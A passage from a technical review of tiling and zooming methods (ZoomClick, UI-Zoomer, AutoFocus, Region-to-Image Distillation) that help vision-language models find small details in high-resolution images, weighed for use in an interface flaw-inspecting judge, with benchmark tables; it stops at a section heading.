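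3. One reader examines each tile, and all the readers work at the same time. A reader receives its tile, the question, and the tile's label and coordinates, but no other tile.
4. Software joins the reports into one text and adds it to the main model's input. It does not pick a winning tile.
5. The main model chooses a region, and the zoom tool cuts that region from the original image.
6. The main model answers or calls a tool again, for up to 15 turns.

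Each report has six fields:

- whether the tile is useful for the question
- how high a priority it deserves
- the evidence visible in it
- a candidate answer
- a box around the evidence
- the reader's confidence

If the question is about the colour of a scarf, most readers should mark their tile as not useful, and one should report the scarf, its colour and its position. The main model can then zoom in to confirm.

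If a tile boundary cuts through the scarf, the main model can give the zoom tool a list of neighbouring boxes, and the tool returns the smallest rectangle that encloses them all. Merging boxes this way also puts two objects in one picture when the question is about their relative position. The system uses only one grid and never subdivides its tiles.

The reduced first view seems worth keeping. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), a 3 × 3 split performed poorly on its own. With the whole image added, it scored 29.5% on a test of mixed visual skills, slightly above the baseline's 28.3%.

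### Recursive tiling in Divide, Conquer and Combine

Wang and colleagues, who introduced HR-Bench, had already used a model to describe tiles in text in 2024. Their method cuts an image into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, until the pieces match the encoder's input size of 336 × 336 pixels. The model describes each of the smallest pieces and lists the objects in it. It then describes each larger piece using the descriptions of the smaller pieces inside it. These descriptions don't depend on the question. When a question arrives, software looks up the objects it mentions, and the model describes the relevant pieces again before it answers.

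Cutting up an image can make a model report objects that aren't there, so the method keeps an object only if the model finds it at two successive levels of division. Removing this filter lowered the average accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on V* and HR-Bench 8K by 4.6 points, and removing the recursive division lowered it by 10.2 points. More levels of division improved answers about single objects but slightly worsened those about relations between objects.

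Describing every piece without a question is close to what a flaw inspector has to do, but two parts of the method would make some flaws harder to find. The filter would remove a false report of a clipped label caused by cutting up the image, but it would also remove a real report of touching letters that the model can see only at the finest level. To save computation, the method also averages neighbouring pieces that look alike, so if two product cards differed only in one corner radius, averaging them would blur the fault.

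### Compared with zooming alone

Tao and colleagues tested three open Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (4B, 9B and 27B). They used V*, both versions of HR-Bench, the visual-search part of TIR-Bench, and ZoomBench, which tests fine detail. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs, first with zooming only and then with the grid as well:

| Main model | TIR-Bench | V* | ZoomBench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
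|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 52.5 → 59.4% | 70.3 → 78.4% | 47.8 → 51.0% | 73.6 → 78.6% | 69.0 → 76.1% |
| 9B | 64.7 → 66.4% | 77.3 → 85.3% | 55.2 → 58.4% | 82.0 → 84.0% | 78.3 → 80.5% |
| 27B | 76.9 → 76.1% | 93.5 → 94.4% | 64.6 → 67.8% | 88.8 → 90.1% | 88.8 → 89.3% |

The grid system had the higher mean in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For the 4B model on V*, the difference was about 15 of the 191 questions. At 27B, only the gains on ZoomBench and HR-Bench 4K exceeded the spread between repeated runs. The loss on TIR-Bench was one question in 120.

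The gain on ZoomBench stayed at about 3.2 points for every model size. Tao and colleagues suggest that the grid helps small models cover the image systematically, which they don't reliably do on their own. Large models may also have had little left to gain on V*, where the 27B model already answered 93.5% of the questions correctly by zooming alone. It had more room to improve on ZoomBench. None of the commercial judges found more than half of ScreenProof's interface faults, so the small differences at 27B don't rule out a useful gain on interfaces.

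HR-Bench's rotated answer options also allow a stricter test, in which a model scores only if it gets all four versions of a question right. For the 4B model, the grid raised this score from 48.2% to 59.0% on the 4K images and from 40.2% to 52.8% on the 8K images. The 9B model gained 3.0 and 4.8 points, but the 27B model gained only about half a point on each. The small models' gains therefore don't come from lucky guesses under one order of options.

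Using a larger model to read the tiles helped only modestly. When a 27B model read them for the 4B main model, accuracy rose by another 1.1 points on HR-Bench 4K and 2.0 on HR-Bench 8K. The main model still had to combine the reports and choose a region, and accurate reports don't help if it chooses the wrong one. In a separate training experiment with zoom only, Tao and colleagues replaced the region the model had chosen with the correct one, and accuracy on those questions rose from 75.2% to 85.0%.

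### What else could explain the gain

Part of the grid's improvement comes from finishing more searches. A search that runs out of turns or input space counts as a wrong answer. On HR-Bench 8K, the 4B model left an average of 75 of 800 attempts unfinished with zoom only and 43 with the grid. Among finished attempts, accuracy was about 76% with zoom only and 80% with the grid, so the gap shrinks from 7.1 points to about 4. This comparison isn't exact, because the two systems finished different sets of questions.

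Accuracy also varies between runs, since a slightly different first crop can change the rest of the search. The 9B model's 8.0-point gain on V* is much larger because of one poor run of the zoom-only system, which left 18 of the 191 questions unfinished. The other two zoom-only runs averaged 80.4%, and measured against them the gain would be about 5 points.

The two systems differed in more than the grid. The grid system received the image's dimensions and had 15 turns, while the zoom-only system had 20 turns, different instructions and no dimensions. Each grid call also added between 9 and 64 reader calls. Running these calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Tao and colleagues did not give the zoom-only system equal computation, for instance by running it several times and taking a vote. When a single graphics processor did all the work in *CVSearch* (Li,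 Kang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 8.30 V* questions a minute after one look, but only 0.68 with ZoomEye's tree search.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the readers seeing the pixels. A tool call adds both text and an image to the main model's input, and Tao and colleagues did not separate the two effects. The grid tool returns only text. One test would be to give the readers blank or shuffled tiles and see how much of the gain remains.

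### Tiles against a single look

These experiments used another search method as the baseline, rather than a single look at the whole image. Tao and colleagues ran some single-look tests but left them out because their records of the scores disagreed. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) includes a single-look baseline for commercial models, using 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in photographs, including satellite and surveillance images.

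In the tiled version, a model received an overview and either four or nine overlapping tiles in a single call. The experiments also included a two-step zoom. In the first call, the model gave the edges of an area to inspect, and the second call showed it that area beside the overview.

| Model | Single look | Overview and tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
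| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

Tiles improved the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. The jump for GPT-6.1 Sol is mostly an artefact of size limits, because OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the photographs at its default setting. On the photographs it accepted, the model was already 79.0% accurate with a single look.

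For 304 of the questions, Claude received the photograph at full size, so the tiles restored no lost pixels, but they still raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. Tiles might therefore also help with a 720 × 1,600 phone screenshot, which Claude doesn't shrink either. On the photographs that Claude did shrink, as it does long web pages, both models gained about 17 points.

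The two-step zoom did about as well as the tiles while using roughly 40% as many image tokens, but it depends on knowing what to look for. A model asked about a car can name the region where the car seems to be, but a request to find any flaw gives it no such starting point. This is a reason to expect tiles to do better than a single zoom for inspection.

### A button on a tile boundary

Fixed tiles can cut through objects. *HiRes-LLaVA* (2024) introduced a test for this problem, with questions about identifying, locating and counting objects on a grid. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) found that a plain 2 × 2 split cut through 9% to 19% of the objects in its images, and that smaller tiles cut through more. According to *MRD* (2025), 112-pixel tiles gave the best overall results on V*, but other sizes did better in several cases because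 such small tiles broke objects apart.

Suppose a web page of 1,440 × 6,000 pixels has a horizontally centred button, 180 pixels wide, labelled "Start free trial". A 4 × 4 grid divides the page into tiles of 360 × 1,500 pixels, and one boundary cuts the button in half. The left tile shows "Start fr" and the right tile shows "ee trial". Both readers see a label that runs off the edge of the tile, so both may report the button as clipped even though it is intact on the page.

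Merging can fix this. The two reports point to the same spot, so the main model passes both tiles to the zoom tool, which returns a crop of 720 × 1,500 pixels. This crop shows the whole button, and the main model can then drop both reports.

Now suppose the button does have a fault: its left corners have a radius of 28 pixels and its right corners a radius of 9. The left and right readers each see two matching corners and report nothing, so the main model has no reason to merge the tiles, and the fault goes unnoticed.

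Overlap prevents this by changing what the readers see. If software extends each tile by 100 pixels across its inner boundaries, the two middle tiles share a strip 200 pixels wide, and the button appears whole in both. Either reader can then compare all four corners. The overlap has to suit the size of the elements rather than the size of the tile. Vohra and Xu used an overlap of one tenth, which would be only 36 pixels here.

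Overlapping tiles repeat part of the page, and narrow tiles repeat a larger share of it. With the extra strips, the four columns have a combined width of 2,040 pixels, 42% more than the page. Four full-width tiles that overlap vertically by 200 pixels add only 10%, and they never cut a centred button down the middle. Tao and colleagues' square grids suit photographs better than long pages. An even number of columns always puts a boundary on the centre line, where designers place many headings and buttons.

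Shi and colleagues proved that splitting an image can't lower a model's expected recall if neighbouring tiles overlap by one object and no tile shows its content at a smaller scale than the whole image did. Software breaks the second condition if it resizes every tile to a standard size without checking the original scale. On one small drawing, GPT-5.4 found every target in the whole image but only 75% of them in tiles shrunk by this kind of resizing.

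The proof assumes that the model does no worse when an object gets more tokens, and no worse when less content surrounds the object. The second assumption fails for flaws that are visible only by comparison. The proof still formally applies if the "object" includes all the pixels the model needs to judge it. But for a button that looks wrong only beside a card 3,000 pixels further down, the tiles would then have to overlap by more than 3,000 pixels, which defeats the purpose of tiling. The main model has to find such flaws itself, from the first view or from separate crops of the two elements.

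Software can also avoid cuts by dividing a picture according to its contents. Li and colleagues divided photographs into regions of similar content instead of a rigid grid. This alone made no clear difference. Accuracy stayed at 84.8% on V*, fell from 73.5% to 72.3% on HR-Bench 4K and rose from 70.3% to 70.8% on HR-Bench 8K. Starting the search with the smallest regions helped more, raising the scores to 86.4%, 76.8% and 74.9%, respectively.

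That result probably understates how much harm tile boundaries do in interface screenshots. A reader can often still answer a question about an object that a boundary cuts, such as what color a scarf is. But a button cut by a boundary looks exactly like one clipped in the interface, and clipping is one of the faults an inspector has to report. Readers know their tile's coordinates, so they could be instructed to ignore clipping at inner boundaries, but without overlap between tiles they would also ignore real clipping there.

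### Asking whether anything is wrong

The biggest change for interfaces is the question. The priority field helps the main model choose among the few tiles that might hold a scarf, but a flaw could be in any tile. A mistaken report also does more harm in an inspection, where any clean tile can produce one and it becomes a false alarm unless the main model checks it. In a search for a scarf, it wastes one zoom, and the main model can still answer correctly.

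Readers also can't see the rest of the page, so they may flag a consistent but unusual style, such as wide letter spacing throughout, even more often than the judges in ScreenProof did. The main model could reduce this risk by noting the page's conventions, such as letter spacing and corner style, after the first look and passing them on with the question. This would need no new tool, because Tao and colleagues' readers already receive the question as text, but the accuracy of the notes would depend on how well the main model can see those conventions in a reduced page.

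Shi and colleagues set a task that is closer to inspection than a question about one scarf. A model received a picture of a symbol and had to mark every instance of it in an architectural drawing, so it couldn't stop after finding the first one. Tiles cut by their rule raised Gemini 4's recall from 0.85 to 0.98 and its precision from 0.89 to 0.93. Claude Opus 5.5's recall rose from 0.83 to 0.92 and its precision from 0.82 to 0.92. Only Gemini's recall and Claude's precision improved by clearly more than chance. The tiles took 7.5 times as many input tokens for Gemini and 5.2 times as many for Claude.

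Precision did not fall, even though duplicate reports from the overlaps counted as errors. But every drawing contained at least three instances of the symbol, so the test can't measure how often a model would mark something on a drawing that has none. The models also had an example to match, which an inspector looking for unknown flaws doesn't have.

The same study supports using a separate reader for each tile. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles into one image without shrinking the symbols, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47. The model received as many tokens per symbol as before but had to search more content in one call. A judge that has to check two hundred elements on a page at once has a similar task.

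An inspector shouldn't let the main model decide whether to use tiles. Tao and colleagues trained the 4B model with a compulsory 3 × 3 grid. When they then let it choose its tools freely, it made a successful grid call on only 9.5% of 200 questions. Skipping the grid may be sensible for questions with a visible target, but a judge that skips it on an interface relies on its first impression.

Software also can't wait for the model to express doubt before tiling a page, because a judge that reports no flaws gives the same answer for a clean page as for a page whose flaws it missed. Doubt was a more useful signal with photographs. Vohra and Xu found that Claude usually admitted uncertainty when a detail was too small, and tiling a photograph only after such a reply came within 1.4 points of tiling every photograph. Running the grid on every page avoids both problems, as long as the readers'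 reports reach the main model in full. In an early experiment, Tao and colleagues thought the grid seemed to bring no benefit, until they discovered that software had cut off 97.7% of the reports.

Training could adapt the readers to open-ended inspection. Tao and colleagues trained the 4B model on 2,197 complete searches and 4,267 tile reports, which covered tiles containing all, part or none of the evidence. Accuracy on HR-Bench 4K rose by 4.2 points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Good boxes were hard to get for photographs. In one of the two sources, a model drew the boxes, and their median overlap with boxes drawn by people was only 0.24.

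Interface flaws are easier to label because faults written into a page's code, as in ScreenProof, come with exact boxes. Developers could therefore produce correctly labeled faulty tiles, clean tiles, and tiles that cut a flawless button in half. The last group matters most for this method because it would teach tile readers that a button cut off by a tile's edge isn't flawed.

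## ZoomClick and UI-Zoomer: how far to zoom, and when

With tiling, a judge has to read the whole page. ZoomClick and UI-Zoomer instead start from the model's first guess and enlarge the area around it, without extra training. Both work on real interface screenshots. Their task is grounding, which means finding the screen position of an element from a description such as "select eraser tool".

### Small icons on large screens

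The main results for both methods are on *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional software. It has 1,581 tasks from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience using a program took its screenshots during their normal work and drew a box around each target. A model's answer is correct if its click lands inside the box.

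The targets fill 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test. On a 3,840 × 2,160 pixel screen, that is a square about 76 pixels wide. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training models to operate interfaces, reports that the largest screenshots are 5,120 × 2,880. Most screenshots in ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the older test, are below 2,560 × 1,440. Li and colleagues also switched off monitor scaling, which normally enlarges buttons and text on high-resolution screens.

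Size is only part of the difficulty. OS-Atlas-7B, the best model in the original experiments, found 28.1% of the targets with a text label and 4.0% of the icons without one. Professional programs have too many functions to label them all, and their designers assume that users know the symbols. Many of these symbols rarely appear on the web pages that models learn from. Enlarging such an icon doesn't show what it means, just as it wouldn't reveal most of ScreenProof's foreign icons.

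Scores have risen quickly since then. OS-Atlas-7B reached 18.9% overall. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The zooming experiments used older and weaker models, so the useful comparison is between each model's scores with and without zoom.

### How ZoomClick narrows the view

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zoom in, Click out*, introduced ZoomClick, which has four settings:

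- **Pre-zoom** picks the starting point. The model predicts a position on the whole screenshot and on each tile of a 2 × 2 grid. If the closest tile prediction is within 50 pixels of the whole-screenshot prediction, the search starts from the tile's point. Otherwise it starts from the whole-screenshot point.
- **Depth** is the number of successive views, counting the whole screenshot as the first. The main setting is 3.
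- **The shrink ratio** is the size of each view relative to the last, normally one half per side.
- **The minimum crop size**, 768 pixels in the main setting, is the shortest side a crop may have.

Each zoom therefore replaces a view of width W and height H with one of max(W/2, 768) × max(H/2, 768) pixels, centred on the latest click. For a 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot, the second view is 1,920 × 1,080 and the third is 960 × 768.

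With these steps, UI-Venus-72B, a model specialised in interfaces, rose from 61.4% to 73.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model, rose from 54.0% to 72.1%, and its accuracy on icons doubled from 24.0% to 48.8%. Pre-zoom accounts for only a small part of these gains, adding 0.6 to 3.2 points at depth 3, depending on the model.

The 50-pixel limit comes from a comparison of successive clicks on the same task. The clicks were 8 pixels apart on average when both were right, and 207 pixels apart when only one was. But Jiang and colleagues left out pairs in which both clicks were wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how often two clicks land close together on the wrong button.

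Two half-size zooms scored 63.9% and one quarter-size zoom scored 62.1%, a difference of about 28 tasks. This may be because the larger first crop leaves more room for error in the first click. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, a quarter-size crop is 960 pixels wide, so it misses any target more than 480 pixels to the left or right of that click. A half-size crop allows an error of up to 960 pixels, and the model can then aim the second crop from a clearer view. The two-step version also uses one more model call.

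Li and colleagues had found the opposite with OS-Atlas-7B. A single crop around the first guess, a method they call ReGround, scored 40.2%, while three rounds of halving scored 31.9%. Their halving had no minimum crop size, and the same model scored only 25.1% with a single crop 512 pixels square. How much context the last crop keeps may therefore matter more than the number of steps.

### How much context to keep

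The best crop size differs between models. The upper two rows of this table are for ReGround's single crop, and the lower two are for ZoomClick's minimum crop size:

| Model | 512 pixels | 768 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 25.1% | 34.2% | 40.2% |
| UGround-7B | 27.0% | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.4% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 65.5% | 63.9% | 63.3% |

Qwen3-VL-32B improved steadily as the minimum crop size grew, from 65.2% with no minimum. UI-Venus-7B did best with a minimum of 384 pixels, at 65.7%. Jiang and colleagues think that general models depend on the wider layout, while specialised ones have learned to recognise icons in small windows. This is a guess based on one model of each kind, and OS-Atlas-7B counts against it, because it is also specialised in interfaces but needed large crops more than any other model in the table. A developer building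 a crop tool for a judge would have to measure the best size for the model in use.

Crops also lose context at the edge of the screen, where many toolbars and sidebars are. If a crop would extend past the edge, software can move it inward at full size or shrink it until it fits. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.1% when crops were moved and 63.6% when they were shrunk.

Telling the model about earlier views made it less accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 54.1% when each round started afresh. Its score fell to 51.0% when they marked the previous click with a red cross, and to 19.0% when they added the previous image along with its click. They conclude that earlier mistakes anchor later answers, but the drop to 19.0% could also mean that this small model handles two images badly. Commercial models did well when Vohra and Xu showed them an overview beside a crop,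 so the result isn't a general argument against keeping the whole-page view.

### When zooming spoils a right answer

To see where zooming does harm, Jiang and colleagues ran UI-Venus-72B on the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks at four zoom depths and recorded whether the click was right at each depth. They built GUIZoom-Bench by sorting the tasks into five groups, based on how soon the model first hit the target and whether it stayed there. In the "easy-mislead" group, the model is right at first but moves to something else after zooming. In the "hard-mislead" group, it finds the target only after zooming and then loses it.

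The published percentages imply that these groups contain 42 and 37 tasks, together 5% of the test. Zooming raised the same model's overall score by 11.7 points, so in grounding the harm is small compared with the benefit.

Most other open models improved on these tasks as zoom depth increased. Qwen3-VL-32B went from 23.8% to 47.6% on the easy-mislead group and from 21.6% to 54.1% on the hard-mislead group. UI-Venus-7B rose from 18.9% to 35.1% on the hard-mislead group, then fell to 29.7% at the fourth depth. Whether a crop misleads depends on the model as much as on the screenshot. Some of the 79 tasks may also reflect chance errors by UI-Venus-72B, since Jiang and colleagues chose them based on that model's errors.

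Most elements in an inspection are sound, so when a close crop causes a wrong answer, the error is usually a false alarm. If close crops led a judge to misread 2% of sound elements, a page with two hundred of them would produce four false alarms.

### Following a wrong first crop

Li and colleagues give an example in which the first error persists. The task is "delete file or folder", and the screenshot shows a file manager with a code editor behind it. The model's first guess landed far from the delete button. ReGround cropped the area around that guess, and the model then chose a file tab in the code editor. A crop 1,024 pixels square extends only 512 pixels from the guess in each direction, so if the button is further away, the model can't find it on the second look.

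Their own search method, ScreenSeekeR, solved this task. It uses GPT-4o to suggest where a control is likely to be and what should be next to it. Here GPT-4o picked out the file manager's window, then the bar at its top, and a grounding model found the button there. GPT-4o checks the result of each attempt, and the search can move on to another area. ScreenSeekeR scored 48.1% overall, 7.9 points more than ReGround. GPT-4o alone could locate only 0.8% of the targets, but its knowledge of how programs arrange their controls was enough to guide the search.

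ZoomClick can correct a wrong first click if the target stays in view. For "select eraser tool", the click was wrong on the whole screenshot and right on the first crop. For "Assembly Constraints", it was wrong on the first three views and right on the fourth, so the main setting, which uses three views, would have returned a wrong answer. But adding a fourth view everywhere lowered UI-Venus-72B's overall accuracy from 73.1% to 72.9%.

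Some errors remain even when the crop contains the target. "View oldest logs" and "Unpin the first mail entry" both failed because the target looked like its neighbours and differed only in its place in a list, which higher resolution doesn't reveal.

### UI-Zoomer's test of uncertainty

ZoomClick zooms on every task. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Zoomer*, let the model's own uncertainty decide:

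1. The model answers the same request eight times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Each answer is a box.
2. Software measures agreement as the average overlap (IoU) between all pairs of boxes. It measures confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answers.
3. The sum of these two numbers is the score S, which can range from 0 to 2. If S is above a threshold, the software accepts the box that overlaps best with the others.
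4. If S is at or below the threshold, the software crops around the average position of the boxes, and the model answers once more from the enlarged crop.

The crop grows with the disagreement. Software first drops the two boxes furthest from the middle of the group. For the remaining six, it calculates a spread σ in each direction:

σ = √(variance of the box centres + average of (box size ÷ 4)²)

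The crop is a square with side max(2γσₓ, 2γσᵧ, 512), where γ is 2.5 for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Suppose the six boxes are 40 pixels wide and tall. If their centres have a standard deviation of 200 pixels horizontally and less vertically, σₓ is about 200 and the crop is about 1,000 pixels a side. If the standard deviation is only 20 pixels, the spread gives a side of 112 pixels, so the crop is set to the minimum of 512. The minimum applies whenever σ is below about 102 pixels in both directions, so for many small icons the crop stays at 512 pixels a side instead of adapting to the spread.

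UI-Zoomer raised UI-Venus-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.0% to 61.8%, and that of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 27.6% to 41.0%. Little of this gain comes from adapting the crop. With UI-Venus-7B, fixed crops of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 of the screenshot's size scored 55.22%, 59.58% and 61.35%. The adaptive crop scored 61.80%, which is only about seven tasks better than the best fixed crop. Accuracy was still rising as the fixed crops shrank, and Tang and colleagues tried none smaller than 0.3.

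### How often it zooms

The threshold determines how many answers the software accepts without a second look. For UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Threshold | Tasks zoomed | Accepted answers that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46% | 70.7% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82.8% | 61.5% |
| 1.0 (main setting) | 97% | 93.5% | 61.8% |

At the main setting, UI-Zoomer accepted only 46 of the 1,581 first answers, so its best result on this test comes from zooming almost every time. At a setting of 0.6, it accepted 852, of which about 250 were wrong. In those cases the model's answers agreed with each other on the wrong place, even though it had been told what to look for and the target was always there.

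Selective zooming is more useful on ordinary screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, three models were less accurate when they zoomed in nearly every case than when they never zoomed, but a moderate threshold made them more accurate than either. Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to easy cases, where the crop removes surroundings that the model was already using well. The gains are modest because accuracy was already high, with UI-Venus-7B rising from 94.0% to 94.9%. Selective zooming also saves computation. But Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold and γ separately for each model and test, and a developer with new pages would have no test scores to tune them on.

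In a later method, *AutoFocus*, Yao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) draw a star at the predicted point and ask a second model whether it marks the right element. If the reply is no, the grounding model makes five more predictions, and software uses their perplexity to size several crops. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the digits it writes, and the researchers found that it was higher for wrong clicks than for right ones. GTA1 models were systematically more confident than others, so the researchers had to raise the factor that converts perplexity into pixels from 50 to 80 for them.

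The three methods compare as follows on ScreenSpot-Pro. Starting scores differ slightly between the papers:

| Model | No zoom | ZoomClick | UI-Zoomer | AutoFocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8–27.6% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.0–50.3% | 65.7% | 61.8% | 67.8% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 59.2–61.4% | 73.1% | 67.8% | not tested |

ZoomClick has no uncertainty test, yet it beats UI-Zoomer with all three models. AutoFocus is best with UI-Venus-7B and worst with another model. It uses a second model to check and choose answers, which may explain part of its lead with UI-Venus-7B. On these large screens, a good series of crops seems to matter more than a good rule for when to crop.

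### From a named icon to an unknown flaw

These methods should transfer best to a judge that has already flagged a possible flaw. If it reports that the "Start free trial" button looks clipped, software can treat the button as a grounding target, enlarge it and have the judge check again. A crop could also improve the reported box, but the grounding scores are weak evidence of that. A click 35 pixels right of centre in a 76-pixel square still counts as a hit on ScreenSpot-Pro, but a box of the right size shifted by the same amount would fail ScreenProof's overlap test.

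The details also differ in size, since icons in ScreenSpot-Pro are usually dozens of pixels wide, while the mildest gap between touching letters differs from a normal one by about a pixel. A crop tight enough to identify an icon may still be too wide to show that gap.

An uncertainty trigger is unreliable for flaws the judge hasn't noticed, and for the same reason software can't wait for doubt before tiling a page. If UI-Zoomer's first step asked for flaws and all eight answers were a confident "none", there would be no boxes to compare, and the software would accept the page without zooming. Even in grounding, which is the easier case, 250 wrong answers passed the 0.6 threshold.

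Repeated sampling could still help with flaws that a judge notices some of the time. If the judge reports a flaw in one answer out of ten, eight independent answers will include at least one report 57% of the time. If it reports the flaw in one answer out of a hundred, that falls to 8%. Repeated sampling would also produce more false alarms, so software could treat a lone report as a reason to zoom rather than as a finding.

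The grounding results show the limit of this idea. UI-Venus-7B was right in 50.0% of tasks with one answer, and at least one of eight answers was right in 58.2%. In the other 41.8%, all eight missed a target named in the request. UI-Zoomer was right in 61.8% of tasks, so in some of the tasks where all eight answers missed, the wrong boxes were close enough to guide a useful crop. When a model doesn't notice a flaw, it produces no boxes near it to guide a crop.

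A judge also needs a different rule for crop size. UI-Zoomer's formula is based on uncertainty about position, but a judge needs to see enough of the page to make a comparison. If eight predicted boxes all fall on the same 40-pixel button, the crop is 512 pixels square, which leaves out a card 600 pixels away that the judge would need to notice a wrong corner radius.

A developer could avoid the trigger by turning inspection into a series of grounding tasks. The judge would list the page's elements, and software would crop each one with its nearest counterparts. The judge would then answer specific questions about each crop, such as whether the corners match or the label is complete. Every listed element would get a second look, even if the judge had no doubts about it. Neither ZoomClick nor UI-Zoomer tests this procedure, and an element missing from the list would go unchecked.

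## TextCall and ZoomBench: where the gain from zooming comes from

ZoomClick and UI-Zoomer raise scores by giving a model a second, closer view, but their experiments don't show why the second view helps. The crop may supply detail that the model couldn't pick out in the full picture. Or the model may do better because it has to write down where to look and what to check for. If the writing explains the gain, a developer could change the judge's prompt instead of adding crops.

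### The same question on the full image and on the crop

*Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a correct crop helps. Its test, ZoomBench, has 845 questions about small details in high-resolution images, each supplied with the crop that contains the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers from the crops. Three of the researchers then checked 1,960 of these question-answer pairs against both the crop and the full image, and dropped those that were wrong, ambiguous or very easy.

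A model takes the test twice, once with the full images and once with the crops. The zooming gap is its accuracy on the crops minus its accuracy on the full images:

| Model | Full image | Correct crop | Zooming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.29% | 78.34% | 19.05 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.33% | 73.25% | 16.92 points |
| GLM-4.5V | 49.23% | 73.61% | 24.38 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.11% | 72.07% | 22.96 points |
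| GPT-5.1 | 47.22% | 70.06% | 22.84 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.87% | 63.08% | 25.21 points |

The models answered many more questions correctly when they were given a crop of the right area. Wei and colleagues conclude that models often overlook details they are able to recognise. Cropping also contributes to the gap by removing distracting scenery and, for any model that shrinks large images, by keeping detail that would otherwise be lost. Some questions may also suit the crop better than the full image, despite the checks. In an example from the question-writing process, a crop shows three tennis balls and the full image shows four, so the correct answer to "how many are visible?" depends on which image the model is given.

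The gap was larger for questions about shape and structure than for reading text. Averaged over these models, MiniCPM-V 4.5 and a model that Wei and colleagues trained, it was 25.0 points for shape and structure and 18.3 for text. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gaps were 25.2 and 8.9 points. In an interface, a crop might therefore help a model more with an odd corner or icon than with the wording of a label. However, the shapes in ZoomBench are much coarser than a corner radius. For example, one question asks whether a statue wears a wreath, a tiara, a headdress or a crown.

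### Training on crops, answering without them

Wei and colleagues also trained small models to find such details in a single look. Their method, Region-to-Image Distillation, uses crops only to prepare the training questions:

1. Qwen3-VL-235B lists the objects in an image, and a segmentation model draws a box around each one. Software keeps the boxes that cover less than a tenth of the image.
2. Software cuts out each box and doubles its size. Qwen3-VL-235B writes questions that this crop alone can answer.
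3. Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V each answer every question four times from the crop. Software keeps a question only if more than six of the eight answers agree.
4. Software draws the box on the full image and adds words to the question that point to the box.
5. Software drops any question that Qwen3-VL-8B already answers correctly more than twice in four attempts.
6. The small model practises on the remaining 74,000 questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers.

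After training, the model receives only the full image, without a box or zoom tool. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 37.87% to 58.11% on ZoomBench, from 86.4% to 91.1% on V* and from 74.6% to 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K. With a zoom tool instead of this training, the same model reached 90.1% on V* and 78.0% on HR-Bench 8K. The trained model had an advantage in this comparison because only it was trained on 74,000 extra examples. Wei and colleagues didn't report results for the trained model with a zoom tool, so crops might still help it.

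About half of the trained model's 20-point gain on ZoomBench came from answering better from the crops, where its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 73.4%, rather than from finding the right place. The other half came from a smaller zooming gap, which fell from 25.2 to 15.3 points. ZoomBench also resembles the training data more than the other tests do, because the researchers built both with the same procedure, though from different images.

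In a smaller experiment with 10,000 questions, the trained model scored 40.95% on ZoomBench when the large model wrote the questions from full images. Writing the questions from crops raised the score to 46.27%, and also drawing the box on the training images raised it to 52.90%. Training with the box seems to teach the model to connect a detail with its place in the whole picture, and the model keeps this ability without the box.

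The trained 8B model also outperformed Qwen3-VL-8B on two tests of interface grounding, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. This suggests that training on photographs carries over to screenshots, at least for elements that the task names.

According to Wei and colleagues, training can replace zooming because a crop usually adds no information to an image the model already receives at full size. They make an exception for images that software shrinks first, because a crop then recovers detail the model never received. By this reasoning, training could replace crops for a phone screenshot that fits at full size but not for a long web page that software has to shrink.

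For interface flaws, the recipe would need a different source of labels, because its labels come from models that see only the crop and can't tell when a corner differs from the rest of the page. If faults are written into the page's code, the correct labels are known without a model's judgment. ProofJudge was trained on whole screenshots with such labels but still missed nearly all the touching letters, so training on whole pages doesn't ensure that a model sees every small detail.

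### TextCall: asking for a crop and getting none

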